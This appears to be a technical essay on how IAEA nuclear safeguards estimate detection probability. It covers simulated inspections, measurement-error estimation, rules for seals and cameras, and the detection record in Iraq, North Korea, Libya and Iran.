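The independence assumption has the opposite effect in this formula, overstating the miss rate when failures tend to occur together. Five stages that each fail 10% of the time give a total miss rate of 41% if their failures are independent, but only 10% if they always fail on the same violations. One failed stage is enough for inspectors to miss a step, so stage failures that occur together help the inspectors. Along a path, misses that occur together help the State, because it escapes only if inspectors miss every step. An analyst who assumed independence in both places would tend to overstate the miss rate for each undeclared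 step and then understate it for the path, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel.

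## Simulations and inspection data that test the assumptions

At declared sites, researchers can test the planned detection probability by simulating an inspection thousands of times, or by comparing the operator's measurements with the inspectors' on the same items. Nobody can run trial inspections of a secret plant to check the miss rates in a path model.

### Simulating an inspection

For *Evaluating Safeguards Statistical Assumptions via Stochastic Simulation*, Gazze, Aghara and colleagues wrote a program that removes material from some items in a stratum, draws a random sample, adds realistic errors to each measurement, and records whether any measurement reveals the loss. The achieved detection probability is the share of runs in which the loss is revealed. They ran the program on typical IAEA inspection data for losses between zero and two significant quantities (SQ). For bulk material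 they increased the loss in steps of 0.01 SQ, and for countable items by the smallest part a State could realistically remove, such as one fuel pin. They first checked that the results matched the IAEA's formulas, then changed the assumptions behind those formulas.

One of these is that a State takes the same amount from every item it falsifies. When the team dropped it, the measurements meant to catch partial defects behaved in complicated ways. Joyce, Annadevula and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Model Simulation for Evaluation Of Spent Fuel Pond Inventory Verification*, show why, using a hypothetical pond with 2,500 spent fuel assemblies. Each assembly has 96 pins and 2 kg of plutonium, so a State needs 384 pins for one SQ. Inspectors check 100 assemblies. They examine 25 with a tomograph that can reveal a single missing pin, 65 with a digital camera that recognises a loss of about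 30% from the faint blue Cherenkov light around the fuel, and 10 with a simpler viewer that recognises only an empty assembly. The detection probability then depends on how the State spreads its removals:

| Pins taken from each assembly | Assemblies falsified | Measurements able to reveal the loss | Detection probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 384 | 25 | 98% |
| 28 | 14 | 25 | 13% |
| 29 | 14 | 90 | 40% |
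| 96 | 4 | 100 | 15% |

The State does best by keeping the loss from each assembly just below the camera's threshold, so the result depends heavily on that threshold. If the camera recognised only losses of at least half an assembly's pins, the State could take 47 pins from each of nine assemblies, and the same inspection would detect the loss only 9% of the time.

Joyce and colleagues then tried unequal removals in a pond of 2,000 assemblies, with a plan that gives 50% detection if removals are equal. If a State takes 4 pins from each of 21 assemblies and 30 from each of 10, the plan detects it 91% of the time. If it takes 95 pins from each of four assemblies and 4 from a fifth, detection falls to 45%, slightly below the planned value. This happens because the State needs to falsify only four assemblies heavily, plus a small theft that only the tomograph can detect, while the plan assumes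 that a State leaving at least one pin in every assembly has to falsify five heavily. The rule in the IAEA's 1982 manual does not round up to whole items, so it would require about 315 measurements with the two better instruments, compared with 259 in this plan, and would cover this case.

Simulation also revealed a mistake in an earlier paper, which had argued that using the less precise instruments first would lower the detection probability. The simulation gave a probability of 91% in either order. Joyce and colleagues traced the discrepancy to a formula that left out ten of the assemblies the tomograph could have detected, then proved that the order makes no difference in this type of diversion.

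Real instruments do not have sharp thresholds. Gazze's team removed plates one at a time from research reactor fuel, measured what was left with a gamma spectrometer called the HM-5, and fitted curves to the instrument's performance. Joyce and colleagues consider a logistic curve the most realistic choice, with the chance of detection rising gradually from near zero to near one as defects get larger. The curve's shape hardly matters in the 91% example, where normally distributed errors give 92%. It should matter more when the State aims just below a threshold.

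### Whole items and unequal items

Rounding to whole items also weakens the proof that protecting each stratum protects the whole plant. The proof assumes that a State taking a fifth of the goal amount from a stratum falsifies a fifth as many items as it would to take the full amount. In *Multi-stratum Detection Probability Calculations for IAEA Safeguards*, Bevill, Krieger and colleagues (2021) used invented but representative data to search for the division of one SQ among strata that gives the State the lowest chance of detection. Their enrichment plant has 500 cylinders of enriched uranium, each with 60 kg of uranium-235, and inspectors measure 44 of them. To take a full SQ (75 kg) from this stratum, a State must falsify two cylinders. To take four-fifths of an SQ, it needs to falsify only one, and inspectors have an 8.8% chance of detecting the loss. If the State takes the rest from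 depleted uranium, the overall detection probability is 11.2%, compared with at least 13.2% if it takes everything from one stratum.

The gap is wider in their plutonium example. Each of four strata has at least a 90.8% chance of revealing the loss of one SQ, but splitting that loss across strata can lower the chance to 84.6%, so the miss probability rises from 9.2% to 15.4%. The search covers only a finite set of splits, so the true minimum may be lower.

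The formula assumes that all items in a stratum hold the same mass. Norman and colleagues tested this assumption with a model in which masses vary at random and the State empties as few items as possible. They examined how the variation changes the expected sample size and the expected chance of selecting a falsified item. Jaech and Donoho (1989), in *Sample Sizes for Attributes Inspection When Strata are Heterogeneous*, had already derived adjusted sample sizes for the same problem at the IAEA.

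The effect can be abrupt. Suppose a State wants 8 kg of plutonium from 100 cans that hold 1.95 kg on average. Four average cans hold only 7.8 kg, so the planners assume that the State must empty five, and they sample 37 cans for 90% detection. If four of the cans hold 2 kg each, the State can get its 8 kg from those, and detection falls to 85%. If the average were exactly 2 kg, the planners would already have assumed four cans, and the same variation would make no difference because three cans would still be too few.

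The approximation in the sample-size formula is harmless by comparison. Krieger and Burr found that it never added more than three samples, which wastes a little effort but does not reduce the detection probability.

### Independence inside the simulations

Bevill and colleagues multiply the strata's miss probabilities, and their formula for identifying a defect treats measurement errors as purely random. In *Statistical Analysis Of Convergence And Error Propagation In Stochastic Model*, Annadevula, Aghara and colleagues (2021) combine strata the same way and call this the "event independence principle". In their example, two strata have detection probabilities of 50% and 60%. The formula gives a combined probability of 80%, and 100,000 simulated draws agree to within a small fraction of a percentage point. The simulation draws a separate value for each stratum, so it confirms the arithmetic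 but doesn't test whether the strata are independent. If one faulty instrument served both strata and the misses overlapped as much as possible, the combined probability would be 60%.

Annadevula and Aghara's later model, described in *Extension of stratum level stochastic model to compute facility level detection probability*, simulates the whole plant at once to save computing time. A simulation of this kind could also give several strata the same calibration error, but the size of that shared error would still have to come from real measurements.

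### Estimating errors from paired measurements

The IAEA gets much of this information from its own inspections. Inspectors measure items that the operator has already measured, and over several years the pairs accumulate. Bonner and colleagues explain how analysts use a method devised by the statistician Frank Grubbs to separate the two sides' errors, even though neither side measures an item twice. Each value is the sum of the item's true content, a systematic error that stays the same throughout one inspection, and a random error:

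operator's value = true value + S_O + R_O

inspector's value = true value + S_I + R_I

Within one inspection the systematic errors shift every value equally and so do not affect the spread. The inspector's values therefore vary for two reasons: the items differ, and the inspector makes random errors. If the two sides' random errors are independent, the covariance between their values comes only from real differences between items. Subtracting it leaves the random error:

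variance of R_I = variance of inspector's values − covariance of the two sets

If the inspector's values have a variance of 10, the operator's have a variance of 2, and their covariance is 1, then the inspector's random error has a variance of 9 and the operator's has a variance of 1. Analysts estimate the systematic errors from how far each side's average shifts between inspections, beyond what random errors and differences between items would explain.

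Grubbs's method fails if both sides share an error. If an unusual container wall distorts both measurements of an item in the same direction, the covariance rises, and the analysts mistake the shared error for a real difference between items. Both sides then look more accurate than they are. The method also assumes that the historical data contain no falsifications. Any that went unnoticed will look like measurement error and loosen future alarm limits.

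The estimates are rough even when the assumptions hold. In simulations by Bonner and colleagues with five inspections of ten items each, the relative standard deviation was 8% to 37% for the estimate of the operator's random error, depending on the shape of the error distribution, and about 50% for the estimate of the systematic error. Bonner and colleagues propose a Bayesian alternative that lets analysts add prior knowledge, for example that the operator's laboratory is probably more accurate than the inspectors' portable instruments.

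A wrong estimate of σMUF, the standard deviation of the material balance, changes both the detection probability and the false alarm rate. Suppose a plant's true σMUF is 2.4 kg, so that a test with a 5% false alarm rate detects the loss of 8 kg with 95% probability. If analysts overestimate σMUF by 50%, they set the alarm limit too high and the detection probability falls to 81%. If they underestimate it by 50%, the false alarm rate rises to 21%.

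Bonner and colleagues measured this effect for a simulated year of monthly balances. In four successive months the State takes an amount equal to one standard deviation of a monthly balance. They assumed an uncertainty of 30% in the random errors and 50% in the systematic ones:

| Test | Detection if the errors are known exactly | 95% range if they are uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Each monthly balance | 15% | 9–41% |
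| Running total of balances | 50% | 11–92% |
| Page's test on the balances | 76% | 34–100% |
| Each transformed balance (SITMUF) | 82% | 59–99% |
| Page's test on SITMUF | nearly 100% | 96–100% |

If a planner reported a 50% detection probability for the running total, the true figure could easily be 11% or 92%. Page's test on the transformed series looks much safer at this plant, but not at a second simulated plant that holds a tenth as much material in stock. Systematic errors in the transfers matter more there, and the same test detects the same pattern of loss only 18% of the time.

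### Errors that nobody predicted

Laboratories can also calculate an instrument's error from its physics and calibration, but the result is usually smaller than the error in paired data. *An Overview of Statistical Methods used in Nuclear Safeguards* (Burr, Bonner and colleagues) gives the example of gamma-ray measurements of uranium enrichment. The calculated random error was about 1% or less, while paired data on drums of uranium dioxide showed 2–4%. Metrologists call the unexplained part "dark uncertainty". A review in the June 2022 bulletin of ESARDA, the European association for safeguards research, attributes it to causes such as uneven material, chemical changes and human mistakes. In one case it cites, the calculated σMUF was 71 times smaller than the value based on the IAEA's published targets for measurement quality. The review warns that alarm limits based only on calculated errors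 would produce far too many false alarms. If limits were based only on paired data, sloppy measurement at a plant would widen them and make diversion harder to detect.

Another study in the same bulletin identified one such hidden cause. IAEA inspectors had noticed that the Cherenkov light from some spent fuel differed systematically from predictions. Branger, Elter and colleagues examined about 300 assemblies of one type and found that the prediction model omitted light from electrons that escape the fuel during beta decay. These assemblies had thin pins and had cooled for only two to five years, and the electrons produced 10–40% of their light. Including the electrons reduced the typical prediction error from 20.7% to 11.6%. A simulation that draws an independent error for each assembly does not include errors like this, which many assemblies share.

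### An early experiment with seven factors

In *Analysis of the Impact of Safeguards Criteria*, Mullen and Reardon (1981) used a computer to test such a model for a plant that makes low enriched uranium fuel. They varied seven inputs: the false alarm probability, the planned detection probability, the goal quantity, the plant's throughput, the operator's measurement accuracy, and the inspectors' accuracy in each of two kinds of test, attributes and variables. They used a Box-Behnken design, which changes several inputs together in a planned pattern and needs far fewer runs than trying every combination. The design can also show whether the effect of one input depends on another, and they found that it often did.

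The achieved detection probability depended most on the inspectors' measurement accuracy, the goal quantity and the throughput. Cost depended mainly on the throughput, the goal quantity and the planned detection probability, which was not among the main influences on the probability achieved. These results come from a model of one type of plant, not from inspections, but they fit the later finding that instruments can limit how much a larger sample improves detection.

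### Accountancy together with cameras and seals

None of these studies, the latest from 2022, tests whether accountancy tends to miss the same diversions as containment and surveillance (C/S). Bonner and colleagues call the detection probability of C/S "difficult to quantify" and leave it out. The closest work, *The effectiveness of sampling plans based on both item-by-item tests*, examines plans that combine two tests within accountancy. Inspectors check each measured item against a threshold and also test the total difference for the stratum. The second test is better at revealing small losses spread over many items. Both tests use the same measurements, so a measurement error can distort both results.

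Testing accountancy and C/S together would require staging diversions against both and recording how often both miss. If each measure misses 10% of diversions, a hundred trials would easily be enough to distinguish independence from complete dependence. Reliably detecting a weak correlation of 0.1 would take about 1,400 trials, and the result would apply only to the kinds of concealment the testers had thought of.

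## Rules for seals, cameras and shared equipment

The IAEA has no measured detection probability for containment and surveillance (C/S), so it relies on rules for which devices should cover a route out of a plant and which results inspectors can accept. If the results are good, inspectors may remeasure less material.

### Continuity of knowledge

A measurement shows what a container held on the day inspectors measured it. To rely on that result a year later, they need evidence that nobody has opened or replaced the container since. Inspectors call such unbroken evidence continuity of knowledge. The walls of a store or the sides of a cask provide part of this evidence, and seals or cameras cover the doors and lids.

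A seal shows that someone has opened a container, but it does not stop them from doing so. In its 2001 glossary, the IAEA describes a sealing system as the container, the wire or other means of attachment, and the seal itself. Inspectors have to examine all three, because a State needs to get past only one. Suppose they would miss interference with the seal 1% of the time, with the wire 2% and with the container wall 10%. The State would choose the wall, so the system's miss rate is 10%, however good the seal is. Richter (2008), in *Containment and Surveillance*, wrote that containment still received too little attention, and that work on verifying it in depth had begun only a few years earlier.

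Inspectorates use cameras because keeping inspectors on site permanently would cost too much. According to the IAEA's *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment* (2011), a camera should take at least two pictures of any item being moved, so that inspectors can see which way it went. If a cask takes at least 20 minutes to cross the field of view, one picture every 10 minutes is enough. This produces about 13,000 pictures in three months, nearly all of no interest. Richter reports that recording only when the scene changes can reduce the number by a factor of up to 20. A more recent course text from ESARDA nevertheless says that inspectorates almost always use a fixed interval, because a badly adjusted trigger can miss the important scene.

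In 2011 the IAEA had about 1,000 cameras at 170 sites and checked about 20,000 metal seals a year. It treats containment and surveillance (C/S) as a complement to accountancy, partly because seals and cameras record events, not amounts of material. A seal can break by accident, and a crane can move an empty container, so according to the IAEA's glossary, an anomaly does not by itself show that material is missing. Inspectors ultimately settle that question by verifying the material.

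An intact seal also preserves any mistake in the earlier measurement. If inspectors seal a can without noticing that it is half empty, even a perfect seal guarantees only that the contents stay the same. The IAEA therefore requires a high detection probability when inspectors verify spent fuel just before it goes into storage casks that are difficult to reopen. Its 2022 glossary also describes systems that compare the operator's declarations with instrument data in near real time. These systems can notify the operator when the records match and it is allowed to take an irreversible step, such as welding a canister shut.

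Richter adds a historical reason for the complementary role of C/S. The drafters of the safeguards agreements were thinking mainly of reactors and plants where inspectors could still reach the material. Much of the material is now in shielded pipework or in thick-walled casks that nobody plans to open for stocktaking. Inspectors rely most on C/S in these places because they have few chances to measure the material again.

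### Single, backed-up and dual C/S

The 2001 glossary distinguishes three arrangements:

- **Single C/S:** at least one device covers each plausible diversion path.
- **Backed-up C/S:** a similar device duplicates the original, in case one breaks down.
- **Dual C/S:** two devices cover each plausible diversion path. They must be "functionally independent" and must not share a tampering or failure mode.

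Its examples of dual C/S are two different types of seal, or seals combined with surveillance. A second camera of the same model helps if the first one's battery fails, but not if the State has learned to deceive that model.

The 2022 glossary still describes dual C/S as a measure the IAEA normally uses where material is difficult to verify, to increase confidence in the results and reduce the need for re-verification. The entry omits the wording about functional independence and common failure modes. The omission alone does not show that the policy changed, because the glossary explains terms and has no legal status.

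### When a result is acceptable

Under the 2001 glossary, a C/S result is acceptable if the device worked as specified, its data confirm the operator's declarations, and there is no evidence of tampering. In a dual system, both devices must meet all three conditions, so a problem with either one can trigger follow-up.

A broken seal gives a "not acceptable" result, and an interruption in the plant's lighting can too. A result may instead be "inconclusive", for example because of a normal operation that the operator declared in advance. Inspectors therefore do not treat a failed camera as one that recorded nothing suspicious. To evade detection by a dual system, a State has to make both devices appear to have worked normally and recorded nothing suspicious.

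This rule requires more follow-up. Suppose each device fails in 3% of inspection periods, independently of the other. With a backed-up pair, if inspectors can use the record from either device, they lose coverage only when both fail, or 0.09% of the time. With a dual pair, they have a result to follow up whenever either fails, or 5.9% of the time. At a store with 200 casks, each with its own dual pair, inspectors would have about 12 results to follow up per period, compared with 6 under single C/S.

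This is awkward because the IAEA uses dual C/S where remeasurement is hardest. The glossary leaves the follow-up actions to the safeguards approach for the facility. Inspectors who face a dozen casks they can't easily open have an incentive to accept an innocent explanation. If they accept it without further evidence, they are in effect relying on one good device and lose the protection of dual C/S.

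### Authentication, testing and joint use

Authentication assures the IAEA that data came from a particular device and that nobody has altered or replaced them. Digital devices authenticate data with cryptography. In cameras that the IAEA planned to introduce from 2012, a sealed core holds all the sensitive data and parts, so a third party can replace other components without affecting the authenticity of the pictures. Under the 2022 glossary, the IAEA cannot use a device's data for safeguards conclusions if someone has compromised a security-critical component.

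Authentication can show that a picture is the one the camera took, but it cannot show that the objects in front of the camera were genuine.

Before the IAEA authorises equipment for use, specialists look for ways to defeat it. The glossary calls this a vulnerability assessment and says the IAEA, outside experts or both may carry it out. For seals, the 2011 equipment guide requires an independent assessor, who may notice a weakness that the designers overlooked. Testing the two devices in a dual system as a pair would also help, since separate tests may miss a method that defeats both.

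The IAEA often shares equipment with the plant operator, the State or a regional inspectorate such as Euratom, which runs the European Union's nuclear inspections. A joint-use arrangement sets out the procedures, along with any extra measures needed to keep the IAEA's work and conclusions independent. The IAEA authorises the equipment for specific cases of joint use. According to the 2011 guide, the new cameras were expected to need no extra security or authentication measures for joint use, because they had built-in seals and used public-key cryptography. In this type of cryptography, a device signs its data with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature.

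These protections concern independence from the operator and do not make two inspectorates that use the same camera independent of each other. If the camera misses a removal, both will miss it, however carefully they examine the pictures. Sharing saves money and can reduce disruption at the plant, but a planner should count the shared camera as one measure.

Johnston and Maerli (2003), in *International vs. Domestic Nuclear Safeguards*, are more sceptical of sharing equipment. A State's domestic security system protects material from thieves and disloyal staff, in a building the State owns and with guards it controls. In IAEA safeguards, the State itself is the possible adversary. It has far greater resources than a thief, and its staff may have unsupervised access to the equipment for months. Johnston and Maerli therefore doubt that the same equipment can serve both purposes without major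 changes or careful analysis. The new cameras answer part of this objection, because the IAEA designed them to reveal interference and protect their data with cryptography, but the State still controls the building.

### What two devices can still share

Two devices can work on different principles and still depend on the same things. Whether that endangers detection depends largely on whether a shared failure is visible:

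| Shared element | Possible effect on both devices | Would inspectors notice? |
|---|---|---|
| Lighting | Two cameras record nothing useful | Usually, because the pictures go dark |
| Power | Both devices stop | Usually, from gaps in the data |
| Supplier or common component | Both have the same design fault | Possibly not |
| Cryptography | False data from both pass as genuine | Possibly not |
| Container | Two seals stay intact while someone enters another way | Only if they examine the container |
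| Host's staff and building | The same people can prepare a deception against both | Possibly not |

A visible failure breaks continuity of knowledge, as happened on a large scale when the IAEA lost its monitoring in Iran. But it also alerts inspectors, and the acceptance rule requires them to follow it up. A silent failure is more dangerous because both devices still give acceptable results. The joint miss rate of a dual system therefore depends much more on shared silent failures than on ordinary breakdowns.

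Backup equipment deals mainly with visible failures. The 2011 guide describes a battery-powered lamp for use when a plant's lights fail, and a camera system that can run for about 48 hours without outside power. Pairing a camera with a seal also avoids the lighting problem, because the seal does not need light.

Standardisation creates a less visible link between devices. From 1998 the IAEA built five camera systems around a single digital module, which let it cover most sites with a common set of parts. Two cameras with different names could therefore have the same fault. One of these systems could also collect data from electronic seals, so a camera and a seal could depend on the same server. To judge whether devices are independent, planners have to check each one's components, data path and keys, and who has access to it.

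Suppose each of two devices misses 5% of diversions, and one percentage point of this comes from a cause that defeats both. If their other failures are independent, the pair misses 1.2% of diversions. That is nearly five times the 0.25% expected from full independence, but still much lower than the 5% missed by a single device.

### Remeasurement after a clean result

The miss rates of a seal and a later measurement can be multiplied only if the measurement is just as likely to detect a diversion when the seal has failed unnoticed. Suppose a seal fails unnoticed in 5% of diversions, and a full remeasurement has a 90% chance of detection. Under that condition, the combined miss rate is 0.05 × 0.10, or 0.5%.

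But inspectors do not carry out the full remeasurement if the seal looks intact. Reducing that work is one of the main reasons for using a seal. If they make only a light check, with a 20% chance of detection, the calculation is

P(missed) = P(seal looks intact | diversion) × P(check misses | seal looks intact) = 0.05 × 0.80 = 4%

This is eight times the first answer. The 10% miss rate applies to a full check that inspectors would make only if the seal looked suspicious. The dependence comes from the inspection plan, so it exists even if a method that defeats the seal never affects the measuring instrument.

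If the State complies and the seals stay intact, inspectors using the light check make 6 measurements at each visit to the plutonium store of 100 cans, instead of 44.

The 4% figure assumes that inspectors always detect the diversion if the seal shows interference. The glossary supports less than that, since only verification of the material finally resolves an anomaly. If the follow-up has a 90% chance of finding the loss, inspectors miss 10% of the 95% of diversions that the seal reveals, which is 9.5% of all diversions. Adding the original 4% gives a total miss rate of 13.5%, which is worse than making the full check every time and using no seal. If the follow-up finds 99% of losses, the total falls to about 5%. A plan that reduces checks after clean results therefore needs a very thorough follow-up whenever a result is suspicious.

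The 5% is the inspectors' estimate without knowing whether the State can defeat the seal, but the State may know. If it diverts material only after finding a reliable way to defeat the seal, it faces only the light check and escapes detection 80% of the time.

Dual C/S takes the reduction further, because two good results can make remeasurement unnecessary. The following comparison again gives each device a 5% miss rate and counts any suspicious result as detection:

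| Arrangement | Chance that remeasurement after a clean result detects the loss | Diversions missed |
|---|---|---|
| No seal, full check | 90% | 10% |
| One seal, full check regardless | 90% | 0.5% |
| One seal, light check | 20% | 4% |
| Dual C/S, independent failures | no remeasurement | 0.25% |
| Dual C/S, one-fifth of each device's failures shared | no remeasurement | 1.2% |
| Dual C/S, all failures shared | no remeasurement | 5% |

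On these assumptions, dual C/S without remeasurement performs better than one seal with a light check unless the devices share more than about four-fifths of their failures. This supports the IAEA's use of dual C/S for material that is hard to reach. But the arrangement relies heavily on each device's miss rate, which nobody has measured against a determined State.

The remeasurement levels the IAEA uses in practice are harder to establish. The C/S entries in its glossaries refer to reducing re-verification but give no figure. Yellin and Walford, from the IAEA and ESARDA's working group on C/S, cite a principle from the Standing Advisory Group on Safeguards Implementation that remeasurement would be unnecessary if C/S gave sufficient assurance that no realistic method could defeat it. They note that the principle does not define "sufficient", and that the IAEA was discussing guidelines for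 deciding when material under C/S needs remeasurement.

Drayer, Sonnier and colleagues, in *Redundant and independent containment and surveillance systems*, also examined how such systems could reduce remeasurement, but left the inspectorate to decide how much equipment is enough. Larrimore, in *IAEA Safeguards Evolution Retrospective*, recalls good early experience with dual C/S under the 1991 Safeguards Criteria and some refinements by 1996. He helped write the Criteria and reports that the IAEA still uses them in some States, but he gives no remeasurement rates. The 20% in the example is one of the IAEA's standard sampling levels, but it is only an illustration. Outsiders cannot calculate the combined miss rate without the actual levels, even if they know how well the seals work.

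### Attempts to give C/S a detection probability

Specialists have tried to quantify C/S since at least the late 1970s. A European group that began work in June 1979 had tasks that included quantifying the assurance from C/S alone and from C/S combined with accountancy (Crutzen, 1980, *Report on the Work of the ESARDA Working Group on Containment*). The group agreed on a procedure for C/S alone.

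In *A Methodology for Evaluation of Containment and Surveillance Safeguards System Performance*, Ellwein, McCord and colleagues present a method for calculating a detection probability for each amount of material and each period over which a State might take it. Their worst case is the diversion strategy most likely to escape detection. They also account for false alarms and equipment breakdowns.

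The removal strategy hardest to detect depends on how the instruments behave. Suppose a State wants to remove 8 kg, and misses are independent across removals and devices. If a camera detects each removal with a probability of 50%, regardless of the amount, a single removal of 8 kg escapes half the time, but eight removals of 1 kg all escape only 0.4% of the time. Taking everything at once is better for the State. A radiation monitor might also detect 8 kg with a probability of 50%, but 1 kg with a probability of only 1%. Eight small removals would then all escape 92% of the time, so spreading them out is better. If the State has to pass both devices, a single removal escapes 25% of the time and eight small ones less than 0.4%. Ellwein and colleagues show that equal removals spread over time are the State's best strategy for instruments whose performance follows a particular mathematical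 form.

Their method takes the performance of each instrument as given, but this is the hardest number to obtain. Engineers can count how often a camera breaks down, but they can't infer from that how often a State could deceive a working one. Testers could stage deceptions, but to show with 95% confidence that inspectors miss fewer than 5% of them, they would need 59 independent trials without a miss. Johnston and Maerli point out that a State can draw on the expertise of an entire nation, so it may find methods that the testers did not try.

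In late 1988 an IAEA advisory group concluded that the detection performance of C/S could not be expressed in numbers comparable to those for accountancy. Yellin and Walford report that the group instead recommended describing the measurable and non-measurable qualities of different systems in a common structure and comparing how well each system performs a defined function. In October 1989 experts met in Vienna to review two methods for doing this, one from the IAEA and one from Walford.

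Comparing two seals can help the IAEA choose between them, but deciding how many measurements an intact seal should replace requires an estimate of how often the seal fails unnoticed. Planners who do not want to defend a single estimate could calculate the miss rate for a range of them. With the light check, seal failure rates of 1%, 5% and 20% give miss rates of 0.8%, 4% and 16%. If 16% is unacceptable, planners need either more remeasurement or another device that does not share the seal's weaknesses.

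Richter gives a more basic reason not to assign a number. In his view, analysts can calculate a detection probability for diversion only at facilities that periodically measure their stocks and flows of nuclear material, not at those where inspectors make only qualitative checks or none at all. He also questions the usefulness of the calculated probability at large processing plants, because the probability falls as the amount of material grows. He concludes that C/S and inspections become more important in both situations.

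## The record of detected and missed violations

Real violations show what States have actually done, including deceptions that testers might not think to stage, and which measures detected them. Iraq, North Korea, Libya and Iran are the most informative cases. In each, foreign governments, defectors or exiled opponents supplied part of the information. Their contribution should be separated from the IAEA's, because if a foreign government pointed out a secret plant, its discovery does not show that inspectors would have found it themselves.

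### Iraq before 1991

Iraq accepted comprehensive safeguards in 1972. In the 1980s, inspectors visited Tuwaitha, a research centre near Baghdad, about twice a year to check the highly enriched fuel of its research reactors, and they found the fuel in place. Meanwhile, Iraq was building a weapons programme that employed thousands of people in other buildings at Tuwaitha and at sites it never declared. Its main enrichment method used calutrons, machines that separate uranium isotopes by bending a beam of ions with large magnets.

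All the IAEA's measures missed this work because they started from Iraq's declaration. Accountancy covered declared material, and routine inspectors could enter only agreed points in declared facilities. Sampling more fuel would not have helped, because the undeclared buildings had no chance of being selected. The IAEA had the right to request a special inspection elsewhere, but it did not usually look for undeclared sites and had little information about where to look. Its yearly conclusion that safeguarded material remained in peaceful use was compatible with nearly everything Iraq was hiding.

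After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere in the country, which no ordinary safeguards agreement does. A defector told American officials about the calutrons, and American intelligence helped show the inspectors where to look. In June 1991 they photographed lorries carrying calutron parts away from a military site. Particles from Tuwaitha also pointed to undeclared enrichment, and in July Iraq admitted it.

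Iraq also violated safeguards at a site that inspectors visited. It irradiated uranium in a safeguarded reactor and extracted a few grams of plutonium, far less than one SQ, undetected by inspectors. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq began a crash programme to extract bomb material from the safeguarded reactor fuel. Inspections were about six months apart, so it might have finished between two visits. Bombing stopped the work in January 1991. Iraq admitted the plan only in 1995, after Hussein Kamel, who had overseen its weapons programmes, defected to Jordan.

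### North Korea in 1992

The IAEA's own measurements showed that North Korea's first declaration was false. The country's safeguards agreement came into force in April 1992, and the declaration included about 90 grams of plutonium, which North Korea said it had separated in a single campaign in 1990. Inspectors took swipe samples from equipment at the Yongbyon reprocessing plant and sampled the plutonium and the waste.

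The laboratories could date the separation because plutonium-241 decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14.3 years. Reprocessing removes the americium, so the clock starts again from zero. After t years, the ratio of americium-241 to the remaining plutonium-241 is approximately

2^(t/14.3) − 1

or 5% after one year, 10% after two and 16% after three. Material from a single campaign should give a single date. The samples gave several, which implied that North Korea had separated plutonium in 1989, 1990 and 1991. The waste did not match the declared plutonium either.

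This check worked because an operator can write any figure in a ledger but cannot easily alter the isotopes in dust it has failed to clean up. However, the samples could not show how much plutonium was missing, and estimates ranged from grams to kilograms.

To settle the amount, the IAEA demanded a special inspection in February 1993 of two buildings that seemed to hold undeclared waste. It knew of them largely from American satellite photographs. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 1994 it unloaded the reactor without letting inspectors record where each fuel rod had been, which destroyed the best remaining evidence of how much plutonium the reactor had made.

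### Libya

Inspectors had visited Libya's research reactor at Tajura, near Tripoli, since the early 1980s, but they did not notice that scientists there were irradiating small uranium targets and extracting tiny amounts of plutonium. The IAEA also did not learn that Libya was secretly importing uranium and, from the late 1990s, buying centrifuges and a weapon design from a smuggling network run by the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan.

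American and British intelligence services had been following the network. In October 2003 the two governments arranged for a ship bound for Libya to stop in Italy, where a search turned up centrifuge parts. Libya had been negotiating with them in secret since March, and it renounced the programme in December. The IAEA then checked Libya's disclosures and helped to trace the suppliers, but its safeguards had not led to the discovery. The IAEA had missed the programme for much the same reason as in Iraq. The purchases bypassed the declared material that inspectors were checking, and the reactor experiments were too small to show up in the accounts.

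### Iran's undeclared sites

In August 2002 an exiled opposition group revealed that Iran was building two nuclear sites, an enrichment plant at Natanz and a heavy water plant at Arak. Building Natanz in secret did not by itself break the rules that applied to Iran at the time. As the IAEA explains in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), the original rule required a State to provide design information only about 180 days before a new facility was due to receive nuclear material. The modified rule requires it as soon as the State decides to build. Iran later accepted the modified rule but stopped applying it in February 2021. It is now the only State with a comprehensive safeguards agreement and significant nuclear activities that does not apply the modified rule.

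The IAEA's swipe samples provided the proof of a violation. In 2003 they showed particles of enriched uranium at Natanz and at a workshop in Tehran that Iran had refitted before letting inspectors sample it. Iran then admitted that it had tested centrifuges with undeclared uranium.

The same division of labour appeared in 2018, when Israel's prime minister publicly named a warehouse at Turquzabad, near Tehran. Inspectors took samples there the following year and found uranium particles. UN News (2025) lists Turquzabad, Varamin and Marivan as three undeclared sites with man-made uranium particles for which Iran has given no technically credible explanation. IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi told the Agency's 35-State Board of Governors that Iran had tried to sanitise the sites (IAEA, 2025). The IAEA concluded that the sites had belonged to an undeclared, structured nuclear programme that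 lasted until the early 2000s.

Iran disputes what this proves, and its Permanent Mission argues in the *Explanatory Note on the Report of the Director General* that the lack of any evidence of diversion to military purposes confirms that the programme is peaceful. Particles show that someone handled uranium at a place, but not why, so the IAEA has to infer the purpose from other information. Inspectors also took the Turquzabad samples more than a decade after the end of the programme they attribute the particles to, so the detection was not the "timely detection" that safeguards aim for.

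In Iraq and Iran, swipe samples were good at identifying undeclared work once inspectors reached the right building, but reaching it was the less reliable step. Suppose swipes reveal uranium work at 90% of the sites where it took place, but inspectors learn of only one such site in five. The detection probability is then 0.2 × 0.9 = 18%. Perfect laboratories would raise it only to 20%, while learning of twice as many sites would raise it to 36%.

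### Iran from 2022 to late 2026

In 2015 Iran made a deal with six powers that limited its nuclear work and added monitoring beyond ordinary safeguards, including at the workshops that make centrifuge parts. Iran stopped giving inspectors access to those workshops in February 2021, after the United States had left the deal. In June 2022 it removed all the cameras and monitors the IAEA had installed under the deal. The IAEA (2025) reported that it had lost continuity of knowledge of Iran's centrifuges, rotors, bellows, heavy water and uranium ore concentrate, and could not restore it. Inspectors could later count every centrifuge Iran showed them, but without a record of production they could not tell whether Iran had others.

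Ordinary inspections of nuclear material continued and were still producing precise figures in June 2025. The IAEA estimates that on 13 June Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%, of which inspectors had verified 432.9 kg, or 98%. At 60% enrichment, the stock contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or 10.6 SQs. The unverified 8 kg contains about a fifth of an SQ.

On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance over the undeclared sites. Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan the same day, and inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites that day, and the United States joined on 22 June. The IAEA stopped its verification work at once, and by the end of June it had decided to withdraw all its inspectors for their safety. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation.

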